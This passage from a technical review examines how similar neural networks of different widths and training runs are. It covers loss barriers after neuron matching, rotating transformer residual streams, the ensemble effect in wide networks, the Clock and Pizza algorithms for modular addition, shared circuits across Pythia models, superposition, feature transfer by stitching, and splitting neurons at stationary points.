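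Some of the remaining barrier arose simply because averaging two imperfectly correlated neurons reduces their variance. Suppose two matched neurons have input sums with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is σ²·(1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.5 this is 0.75σ², so the standard deviation falls to 0.87σ. The next layer receives this weaker signal and weakens it further. If every layer had the same effect, the standard deviation would fall to about 24% of its original value after ten layers. The biases don't shrink in the same way, so the deep layers of the merged network give almost the same output whatever the input. Jordan and colleagues named this problem variance collapse.

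REPAIR (2023) corrects each neuron of the merged network separately. It measures the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's input sum in both original networks and mixes them in the same proportion as the weights. It then shifts and rescales the merged neuron's input sum to have that mean and standard deviation. Batch normalisation already standardises input sums using stored statistics, so networks that use it only need those statistics measured again after merging.

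REPAIR can lower a barrier considerably without making any two neurons more alike. The corrected network also does not lie exactly on the straight line between the two original networks. A low barrier after REPAIR is therefore weaker evidence that the original networks' weights are close than the same barrier without it.

### Rotating and widening a transformer

Reordering alone leaves substantial barriers between transformers. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared vector, the residual stream. Before a layer reads the vector, RMSNorm normalises it by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so one can rotate the whole stream without changing what the network computes, as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. (The older LayerNorm can be rewritten as RMSNorm by moving its other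 operations into neighbouring matrices.) Theus and colleagues therefore align transformers with one rotation of the stream, along with reorderings of neurons and attention heads.

The experiments used vision transformers with six layers and 256-dimensional vectors, and small GPT-2-type language models with 512-dimensional vectors. The table gives the loss barriers between independently trained networks of equal width.

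| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching with rotations removed the barrier between the vision transformers, but it had the advantage of training directly on the loss of mixed networks. It also needed a good starting point. When Theus and colleagues started it from weight matching, the barrier on CIFAR-10 reached zero within one or two passes through the data, but when they started it without prior alignment, a barrier remained after 15 passes. Learning kept essentially the same pairs of neurons and heads that weight matching had found, and changed the rotation only slightly.

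The same symmetry makes it possible to compare transformers of different widths. Let O be a matrix with M rows and N columns, where M is larger than N. If its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, then OᵀO is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector z of N entries by O gives a vector of M entries with the same length. Widening the stream then takes three changes:

1. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by O, so that the stream carries O·z instead of z.
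2. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Oᵀ, which turns O·z back into z.
3. Multiply the reading matrices by √(N/M) as well. RMSNorm scales a vector to length √N in the narrow network and √M in the wide one, and this factor cancels the difference.

For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so RMSNorm turns it into √2·(3, 4)/5, or about (0.85, 1.13). The simplest O for widening it to four dimensions adds two zeros. RMSNorm then gives √4·(3, 4, 0, 0)/5 = (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), and multiplying by √(2/4) and dropping the zeros gives about (0.85, 1.13) again. Another valid O spreads each entry equally over two positions. Alignment can use whichever valid O brings the widened network closest to the large one.

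Theus and colleagues tried this on vision transformers with vectors of 256 and 512 dimensions, trained on CIFAR-10. With both weight matching and learned matching, the loss rose noticeably near the smaller network. They report zero-loss paths for learned matching only when the mixture is weighted towards the larger network. They plot the loss curves but give no barrier values to compare with those in the table. The two networks were not linearly connected by the usual definition, which covers the whole line between them.

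One reason to expect this is that the widened network writes only to a 256-dimensional subspace of its 512-dimensional stream. O determines which subspace that is, but can't increase its dimension. The two networks could therefore have equal weights after alignment only if the large one also left half of its stream unused.

Low loss close to the larger network is weak evidence of a relation, because small changes to a wide network's weights in almost any direction barely affect its loss. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of trained image classifiers in random directions, as far as the distance to another trained network. Once the classifiers were made modestly wider, this hardly affected their accuracy or loss. A convincing result for networks of unequal width would have to show that moving towards the small network gives lower loss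 than moving the same distance in a random direction.

### Low barriers between networks that don't match

The main experiments by Ito and colleagues raise a more serious problem for the barrier test. They trained pairs of increasingly wide classifiers from different random weights and averaged each pair without reordering the neurons. The averaged network's accuracy rose with width until it was close to that of the originals. At the largest widths, randomly reordering the neurons before averaging made little difference.

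The loss remained high at first, but only because the averaged network was underconfident. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature, makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing which class ranks first. Ito and colleagues fitted the temperature on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. The table gives the resulting barriers halfway between the networks, with accuracy in percentage points.

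| Network and data | Widening | Accuracy barrier, no reordering | Accuracy barrier, weight matching | Loss barrier, no reordering | Loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

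In three of the four cases, the average barrier was higher after weight matching, though results varied widely between repetitions. At these widths, a low barrier doesn't require matching neurons.

Network A shows why. We can add two silent neurons, whose weights are all zero, after A's own two, and two more before those of any other two-neuron network C, even one that shares no weights with A. Averaging the weights of the padded networks then pairs each working neuron with a silent one, which halves the working neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Each neuron contributes a quarter of what it did before, so the output is (A(x) + C(x))/4. This is half the average of the two outputs, so multiplying by 2 gives the output of an ensemble of A and C.

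Trained networks don't divide up their neurons so neatly, but wide ones come close to having the same effect. Suppose a layer of the averaged network receives c·(z_A + z_B), where z_A and z_B are the activations in the original networks and c is a constant. Its weights are (W_A + W_B)/2, so its neurons compute the input sums

(c/2)·(W_A·z_A + W_B·z_B + W_A·z_B + W_B·z_A)

The last two terms are interference, in which the weights of one network act on the activations of the other. Ito and colleagues call the case where both are zero reciprocal orthogonality. If the ReLU also treats the two remaining terms almost as if they were separate, each layer of the averaged network passes on the sum of the two networks' activations, with its scale halved. After four layers the logits are one eighth of the ensemble's average, and dividing them by a temperature of one eighth restores them.

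The measurements fit this account. As width grew, the interference terms shrank relative to the others in every layer but the first, and the outputs of the averaged networks became nearly proportional to those of the ensembles. Most neurons in the wide networks were almost inactive, and the active ones in two independent runs overlapped less as width grew. Ito and colleagues attribute this to the low rank of the weight matrices relative to their width. Each network responds to only a few directions, and in a large enough space two such sets rarely coincide.

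This explanation is incompatible with the one Zhou and colleagues gave in 2023, that low barriers appear when (W_A − W_B)·(z_A − z_B) is close to zero. The product is near zero when the two networks have nearly equal weights, as after a successful match, or when they are copies that shared the first part of their training. But if the networks have equal weights and equal activations, W_A·z_B equals W_A·z_A, so the interference is as strong as the signal. The barrier can therefore be low because two networks have nearly the same weights or because their weights are nearly orthogonal, and we can't tell which from its height alone.

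Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, even use reordering to keep networks apart. Instead of placing similar neurons opposite each other, they look for the order that minimises

‖W_A·π·z_B‖² + ‖W_B·πᵀ·z_A‖²

averaged over the inputs. They also add the weights of the two networks rather than averaging them, which avoids the halving at every layer. With this method, networks became linearly connected after temperature correction at smaller widths than without reordering. It could also merge a network that recognises handwritten digits with one that recognises items of clothing, a case in which weight matching struggled. The merged predictions were close to those of an ensemble.

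Given the results from the digit and clothing networks, it is hard to take a low barrier after reordering as evidence of shared weights. Entezari and colleagues conjecture only that a suitable order of the neurons exists. This could be true because the order matches similar neurons or because it keeps the two networks from interfering with each other.

The ensemble effect has limits, though. Ito and colleagues' 2025 experiments used small image datasets and networks far wider than developers normally use for such data. With Sophia, an optimiser that takes the curvature of the loss into account, barriers stayed clearly above zero in every case except the fully connected networks on MNIST. The role of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, is unclear. Ito and colleagues report large barriers for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 when weight decay is weak, and attribute them to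 the higher rank of the weights. Yet they report in an appendix that weaker weight decay is associated with smaller barriers in sufficiently wide networks.

At ordinary widths, plain averaging usually fails badly, so the ensemble effect can't be strong there. If weight matching then removes most of the barrier, the most likely reason is that it has paired neurons that really are similar, since it maximises similarity. The match may still be partial. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) found that weight matching mainly aligns the dominant singular directions, those along which a weight matrix stretches its inputs most. The remaining directions can differ considerably without raising the loss.

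The inference is less secure for learned matching, which minimises only the loss and could in principle reduce interference instead of pairing similar neurons. In Theus and colleagues' transformers, however, learned matching stayed close to the weight-matching solution, which favours similarity. Studies would give more direct evidence if they reported how close the matched weights are, how strongly matched neurons correlate, and how much both figures improve on a random order. In Ito and colleagues' wide networks, for instance, weight matching clearly increased the overlap between active neurons, even though a low barrier didn't depend on it.

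### Networks whose features keep their positions

Alignment would be unnecessary if every training run put the same feature in the same neuron. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, call this neuron identifiability and ask what it takes to produce it. They study layers whose weights have the form

F + D ⊙ W

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. F and D are random but identical in all runs, and only W is trained. For example, D can be a mask of zeros and ones, with F supplying constant values wherever the mask blocks training. The neurons are then no longer interchangeable, because each has its own pattern of fixed and trainable weights.

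That is not enough, because real inputs vary along far fewer directions than they have entries. A neuron that doesn't receive a pixel as input can often recover its value from correlated pixels. Bürgin and colleagues measure how difficult a feature is for a neuron by the size of the smallest trainable weights that let the neuron compute it. If two neurons can swap features without needing much larger weights, which neuron learns which feature still depends on the random initial weights. When the fixed weights are large, a swap requires large trainable weights, because they must first cancel the fixed ones.

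Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agreed with this analysis. Fully connected networks with large fixed weights were linearly connected without alignment, and residual networks were partly so. Masked networks whose fixed weights were all zero had high barriers until activation matching reordered their neurons, like standard networks. When the fixed weights were large enough, the neurons' original order had a matching score almost as high as the best order that activation matching could find, and much higher than a random order. So in these networks, unlike in the ensemble case, the low barrier came with similar neurons in the same positions.

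Accuracy also fell more when the data had fewer independent directions. On artificial data with 32 directions, a network halfway between two trained networks was 6.1 points less accurate than the originals. With 8 directions the drop was 15.7 points, and with 2 it was 46.4, although the fixed weights were on the same scale. When 64 neurons share a two-dimensional space, some of them must have similar fixed weights and can easily exchange features.

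This kind of agreement is weak evidence of what training alone would do. Both runs contain the same matrix F, so their weights had much in common before training started. Bürgin and colleagues also prove that when the fixed weights dominate, a network with one hidden layer stays close to its random starting features and can't approximate certain functions well. Tying features more firmly to positions therefore makes the network less able to learn new ones.

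A pruning mask shared by two runs is a special case of this design, with D as the mask and F equal to zero. Such a mask had a strong effect only when a few input entries carried most of the variation. Bürgin and colleagues showed this with data that had two underlying values, each copied to between one and ten input positions. With few copies, many neurons did not receive one of the values, and independently trained networks were linearly connected without alignment. With ten copies, most neurons received both values, and the barrier was high.

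## Features and algorithms in models of different sizes

Two networks may compute the same things even if their neurons can't be paired one to one, because several neurons in one network can together represent what a single neuron represents in the other. Networks of different sizes trained from scratch are broadly similar in this sense, but less so when compared in more detail. Networks with perfect accuracy on the same task can use different algorithms.

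### Similarity of whole layers

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, tested whether wide networks learn more similar solutions than narrow ones. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each of two layers so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over a set of inputs. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. Reordering, rotating or rescaling the neurons does not change these correlations. Morcos and colleagues weighted each correlation by how much of the layer's output its direction accounts for, because a plain average would count a direction that carries almost no activity as much as one that carries most of it. They defined the distance between two layers as one minus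 the weighted average.

In one experiment, groups of five convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-10, each network from different random weights. The standard version had 11 convolutional layers with 64 to 512 channels, and the groups ranged from a quarter of this width to seven times as wide. The distances between networks in a group shrank as width grew. To keep layer size from influencing the result, only 128 randomly chosen channels of the final layer were compared at every width. Any bias from this should have made the wide networks look less alike, so the trend is probably real.

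The trend fits the mean-field picture, in which wide layers are larger samples from one distribution. Morcos and colleagues suggested instead that large networks are more likely to contain the same small subnetwork, with initial weights that happen to train well. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. They also compared each network only with others of the same width, so the results don't show whether narrow networks resemble wide ones. Wider networks were also more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance across pairs of networks was −0.96.

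Learning rate mattered as well as width. When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical architecture at various learning rates, the networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to learning rate, although all had similar training loss.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used CKA to compare networks of different widths and depths. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard width, using ten random seeds for each shape. When two small networks differed only in their random seed, their layers were about as similar to each other as the layers within one such network. Networks of different shapes also had similar representations, usually in layers at the same proportional depth, so the middle of a shallow network corresponded to the middle of a deep one.

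The largest networks were an exception. Each contained a long run of late layers that were nearly identical to one another but very different from the corresponding layers of any other network, even one of the same shape. Nguyen and colleagues call this the block structure. It depends on the size of the network relative to its data, because narrower networks developed it as well when the training set was smaller. (Vyas and colleagues likewise saw networks of different widths diverge when they trained repeatedly on a small dataset.)

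Nguyen and colleagues traced the block structure to a single direction that carries most of the variation in these layers. Such a direction can dominate the CKA score, as one can see by writing the score in terms of principal components, the independent patterns of variation across the inputs:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ·μⱼ·⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the components of the two layers, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the amounts of variation they carry. Suppose that in each layer one component carries 9 units and ten others carry 0.1 each. If the two large components coincide and the small ones are unrelated, CKA is 81/81.1, or 0.999. If the ten small components coincide and the large ones are unrelated, CKA is 0.1/81.1, or 0.001. The small components barely affect the score, even though a network could use any of them for its task. The low scores between large networks may therefore reflect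 one large component, and they are poor evidence about the other components in those layers.

CKA can also miss differences in behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 ResNets with 62 layers of standard width and 100 with 14 layers of double width. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable average accuracy but differed on individual images by much more than chance would explain. On ImageNet, networks with extra width and networks with extra depth had significantly different accuracy on 419 of the 1,000 classes. The differences were small. For example, the wide networks scored 74.9% on buildings and landforms, compared with 74.6% for the deep networks, and 72.1% on consumer goods, compared with 72.4%.

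### Two algorithms for modular addition

To find out whether networks follow the same steps, researchers have to take them apart, which is easiest on simple tasks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Many of these networks place the numbers on circles, with the number a at the point

Eₐ = (cos(w·a), sin(w·a)), where w = 2πk/59

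and k is a whole number that varies from circle to circle. With 12 in place of 59 and k = 1, this is an ordinary clock face.

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described earlier, adds the two angles, just as a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. It uses the identity cos(w·(a+b)) = cos(w·a)·cos(w·b) − sin(w·a)·sin(w·b) and a matching one for the sine. Both identities multiply terms that depend on a by terms that depend on b, and attention can compute these products. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w·(a+b−c)), which is highest for the correct sum.

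Zhong and colleagues discovered a second algorithm, which they named Pizza. It needs no multiplication of the inputs.

1. Average the two points. Their midpoint is m = cos(w·(a−b)/2) · (cos(w·(a+b)/2), sin(w·(a+b)/2)). It lies at half the wanted angle, or exactly opposite if the first cosine is negative.
2. Take absolute values, which a pair of ReLU neurons can do because |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z). Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, subtracting the absolute value of m's second coordinate from that of its first gives roughly |cos(w·(a−b)/2)|·cos(w·(a+b)). This doubles the angle and removes the ambiguity of sign. The same operation on a copy of m turned by 45 degrees gives the sine.
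3. Compare the result with each candidate c, which gets the score |cos(w·(a−b)/2)|·cos(w·(a+b−c)).

The algorithm is called Pizza because the midpoints that lead to a given answer fill two opposite slices of the circle. Its weakness is that the first factor in the score shrinks as the two numbers get farther apart on the circle. On a clock face, this factor is 0.87 for 1 + 3 but only 0.26 for 1 + 6. It is zero for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, because the points in each pair are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles still had perfect accuracy.

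Two measures distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity measures whether slightly moving the point for a changes a candidate's score in the same way as moving the point for b. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. Pizza uses only the sum of the points, so its value is close to 1, while Clock multiplies them and has a lower value. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread among all pairs. It is low for Pizza, where the difference largely determines the score. A network with attention fixed at a constant had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, which suggests Pizza. A standard transformer had values of 0.33 and 0.85, which suggests Clock.

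Zhong and colleagues then varied the width of one-layer transformers from 32 to 512 and blended learned attention with constant attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention tended to use Clock, and those with mostly constant attention tended to use Pizza. The proportion of learned attention at which networks switched from Pizza to Clock rose with width, so at some intermediate proportions a narrow network would usually learn Clock and a wide one Pizza from the same data. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention, which still multiplies by single numbers.

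All the networks in this comparison had perfect validation accuracy, so accuracy could not be used to tell the two algorithms apart. A similarity score for the input layer could also fail to distinguish them, because both algorithms start by placing numbers on circles. Some networks seem to use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. The comparison left out most of the networks, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed their numbers on circles. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out their algorithms.

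*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. The Chinese remainder theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Because 59 is prime, it has no such exact scheme, but a network can use approximate remainders. In a Pizza network, neurons for a circle with k = 15 responded to numbers about 59/15, or 3.93, apart, which is almost like sorting numbers by their remainder after division by 4. Several groups of neurons with different spacings together identify the answer, and the paper finds the same pattern in a Clock network. Whether a narrow and a wide network use the same algorithm can therefore depend on how much detail one uses to describe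 it.

### A shared circuit in language models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found considerable agreement between language models of different sizes. They studied Pythia, a family of models that share a design and a training set. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of components (such as attention heads) and connections that is sufficient to perform the task. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with activations from an altered input and checked that the model's answer stayed the same.

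Their most detailed case was the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". The circuit works in three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this on, so that later heads pay less attention to the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

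Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step mattered by disabling its heads. They divided the effect on the output by the effect of disabling every head that could have influenced the next step. This ratio was generally above 50% in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads of the last step. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, never learned the task. In the others, the name-mover heads appeared after similar amounts of training, between two and eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

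The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models did. Circuit size also correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks. Even within a single model, individual heads changed function during training. One name-mover head in the 160-million-parameter model abruptly stopped copying names after 30 billion tokens, but the scores for the algorithm as a whole stayed steady. If the same algorithm can move between heads during one training run, finding it in two models of different sizes is no reason to expect their weights to match.

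This comparison is much coarser than the one for modular addition because it identifies heads by what they do. Two models could both have name-mover heads but use different calculations to choose what to copy. A score of 50% also means that other mechanisms could play a large part. Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps in the smallest model that could do the task and then looked for the same steps in larger ones, so they could have missed any additional steps in the larger models. They caution that they studied only one family of models and only tasks simple enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

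### More features than neurons

Small and large networks could also use the same features without having any matching neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a layer can store more features than it has neurons. Their simplest model had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

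This works only for rare features, because the model can misread features that are present together. In an example where each of the five directions has length 1.2, the model reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored point and the feature's direction, subtracting 0.45 and applying the ReLU. If one feature is present with value 1, its own reading is about 1 and the other four are zero or nearly zero. If two features that aren't neighbours in the pentagon are both present with value 1, their own readings are both zero, and the feature between them wrongly reads 0.44. When each feature is present one time in ten, independently of the others, two given features coincide only 1% of the time, so the error is rare enough to tolerate.

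Each of the two dimensions in this model helps store several features. In a network with five neurons, every feature could have its own neuron, and none of those neurons would match either dimension of the smaller network. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which features don't overlap. They propose defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit the definition is slightly circular. Their evidence came from tiny networks and artificial data, and they say it is very unclear how well it applies to real models.

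Superposition also limits what a linear comparison can find. A linear map from two dimensions to five puts all the stored points in a single plane, so it can't give each feature its own neuron. Separating the features requires a nonlinear step, such as the ReLU above, and relies on few features being present at once.

The data and the training settings affect which features a small network keeps. The toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) had 1,000 possible features and represented the more frequent ones better. They stored most features either at nearly full strength or hardly at all. Changing the weight decay changed how much the features overlapped. Two narrow networks trained with different amounts of weight decay might therefore differ in how many of a wide network's features they contain.

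### Carrying features from small models to large ones

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested whether features of small language models also exist in larger ones. They used stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector). They fitted the map to turn one model's activations into the other's on the same text. They did this in each direction and trained the two maps to undo each other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss for three pairs of models (lower is better).

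| Small / large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small model first, then large | Large model first, then small | Large, via the small model's space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M / 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small / medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B / 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Uniform guessing among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the stitched models clearly do better than chance. Much of the information that one model's late layers use can be extracted linearly from the other model's activations. But no stitched model did better than the small model alone, so GPT-2 medium's late layers, when fed by GPT-2 small, performed no better than GPT-2 small's own late layers. The fitted map may also perform some of the computation itself, since for the GPT-2 pair it contains nearly 800,000 weights.

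The last column comes from a different test, which maps the large model's activations into the small model's space and straight back without running any of the small model's layers. GPT-2 medium's loss rose by only 1.4% when its 1,024-dimensional activations passed through 768 dimensions in this way. This is good evidence that the larger model can do without some of its dimensions at this layer, but not that the two models share features.

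To compare features more directly, Chen and colleagues used the affine maps to move sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from small models to large ones. An SAE is a separate small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature. The transferred SAEs did better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the large model, partly because they could only describe as many dimensions as the small model has. In the transfer from Gemma-2 2B to 9B, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. However, an SAE for Pythia 160M that started from a transferred one needed 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance.

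Chen and colleagues also examined which features transferred well between the GPT-2 models. They had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but a different subject, such as a list of animals in place of a list of fruit. They classed a feature as structural if it responded to all versions and as semantic otherwise. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may therefore use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, but their sorting method was rough and they measured transfer only by correlation.

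Even a feature that transfers well can take on another role. One feature in GPT-2 small switches off a later attention head, and after the transfer it did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium. But the transferred feature also helped activate attention there, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

A more practical test is to steer a large model by adding a direction found in a small model to the large model's activations. Chen and colleagues transferred directions that make Gemma-2 models answer in another language. These worked for some languages and hardly at all for others, and worked better for more frequent languages. Steering towards particular answer formats was less successful.

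Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tried this over a much larger range of sizes. He built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, to make the model continue a solution instead of stopping to double-check. He then used affine maps to transfer the direction to larger Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion parameters. After he tuned its strength for each model, it shortened the output by 30–35% at all four sizes on 400 mathematics problems. On harder competition problems, it also lowered accuracy by three to seven percentage points at every size. Output length is a coarse test, since a direction could shorten the output without representing the same feature in every model.

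Some of the smaller models in these transfer experiments weren't trained independently of larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama3-8B with directions from models of one and three billion parameters. Meta reported making Llama models of those sizes by pruning, so they may have inherited their features from a larger model. The smaller Gemma-2 and Qwen3 models reportedly learned in part from the outputs of larger models, which could also make their features more like those of the larger models. The Pythia and GPT-2 pairs are therefore better evidence about training from scratch, but the larger model in each pair is only two to three times as big as the smaller.

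## What a narrow network can keep of a wide one

Mathematical results partly show how similar narrow and wide networks could be, whereas comparing trained networks shows only how similar they turn out to be. Every narrow network has exact equivalents among wider ones, and some wide networks have close equivalents among much narrower ones, though training doesn't necessarily lead to these equivalents. When a network is too small to reproduce a larger one, its best approximation may be to copy some of the larger network's neurons and combine the others.

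### Splitting a neuron

Splitting a neuron widens a network without changing its function. Two new neurons replace one that has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. Both have incoming weights w, and their outgoing weights are λa and (1−λ)a, which add up to a for any real number λ. For example, splitting the neuron (1, 2) of network A from the first section with λ = 0.25 gives (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), while λ = 3 gives (1, 6) and (1, −4). Either pair contributes 2·relu(x) to the output, as the original neuron did.

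Splitting also preserves stationary points, the weight settings at which all gradients are zero and gradient descent comes to rest. The gradients for a neuron are

outgoing weight: Σ e·σ(w·x)

incoming weights: a·Σ e·σ′(w·x)·x

where the sums run over the training examples and e is the error on each one (the output minus the wanted value, for squared error). Splitting leaves e and w as they were. The first gradient doesn't contain a, so if it was zero for the original neuron, it is zero for both copies. In the second, splitting only replaces a with λa or (1−λ)a, and a multiple of zero is still zero.

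Fukumizu and Amari proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999). Each stationary point of a narrow network becomes a line of stationary points in a network with one more neuron, with one point for each λ. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) extended the construction to deep networks. The general result is known as the embedding principle, after *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). It holds that the loss landscape of a deep network (its loss as a function of all its weights) contains every stationary point of every narrower network of the same depth. The principle also covers convolutional networks. A longer paper, *Embedding Principle* (2021), proves that these points form flat subspaces on which the network's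 output stays the same.

Another way to widen a network is to add a neuron with random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. This also preserves the function, but if the narrow network was at a stationary point, the wider one usually isn't. The new neuron's activations normally correlate with the remaining errors, so the gradient for its outgoing weight isn't zero and training starts using the neuron immediately.

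The embedding principle gives an exact relation between the weights of narrow and wide networks, in positions we can write down. But it only shows that these weight settings exist, not that training reaches them. If a wide network reaches a lower loss than any narrow network can, its weights can't be at one of the settings that come from narrow networks.

### When a narrow minimum becomes a saddle

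At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, while at a saddle some small changes lower it and others raise it. Splitting a neuron at a narrow network's local minimum can produce either one in the wider network, because the two copies can now take different weights.

Take a network with one input. Move the incoming weight of the first copy from w to w + (1−λ)δ and that of the second to w − λδ. Since the outgoing weights are λa and (1−λ)a, the first-order effects on the output cancel, which leaves

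change in loss ≈ ½·λ·(1−λ)·H·δ², where H = a·Σ e·σ″(w·x)·x²

and σ″ is the curvature of the nonlinearity. If H is positive, pulling the copies apart raises the loss when λ is between 0 and 1 and lowers it when λ is outside that range. If H is negative, it is the other way round.

With several inputs, H becomes a matrix, and it can be positive in some directions and negative in others. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) calls it the inner Hessian and extends the analysis to any number of copies. The table gives the paper's result for splitting a neuron at a local minimum. A share is the fraction of the original outgoing weight that a copy receives, and the shares add up to 1.

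| Inner Hessian | Splits that stay local minima | Splits that become saddles |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in every direction | All shares positive | All others |
| Negative in every direction | One share positive, the rest negative | All others |
| Positive in some directions, negative in others | None | All |

The theorem assumes one hidden layer, one output, a squared-error loss above zero and a nonlinearity with a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU. If the narrow network fits its data perfectly, every split also has zero loss, so it is a global minimum of the wide network. Ding and colleagues also prove that splitting a neuron at a saddle always gives another saddle.

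Fukumizu and Amari give an example in which a wide network can get stuck at a narrow network's solution. They set the target outputs for 100 inputs to 2σ(x) − σ(4x) plus slight noise, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The best network with one neuron had incoming weight 0.475 and outgoing weight 0.984, and H was 1.91. They split this neuron into two with outgoing weights of 0.492 each and tried a million small random changes to the weights, all of which raised the loss. Yet two neurons with incoming weights 1 and 4 and outgoing weights 2 and −1 would have fitted the data almost exactly. Splitting with λ = 2 instead gives outgoing weights of 1.968 and −0.984. The network still computes the same function but is at a saddle, so training can improve it.

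A network can eventually escape such a minimum. Training on one example at a time makes the weights drift randomly along the line of equivalent points until λ leaves the safe range and the loss can fall. Fukumizu and Amari started a network with three tanh neurons close to one of these minima. The loss barely changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped steeply.

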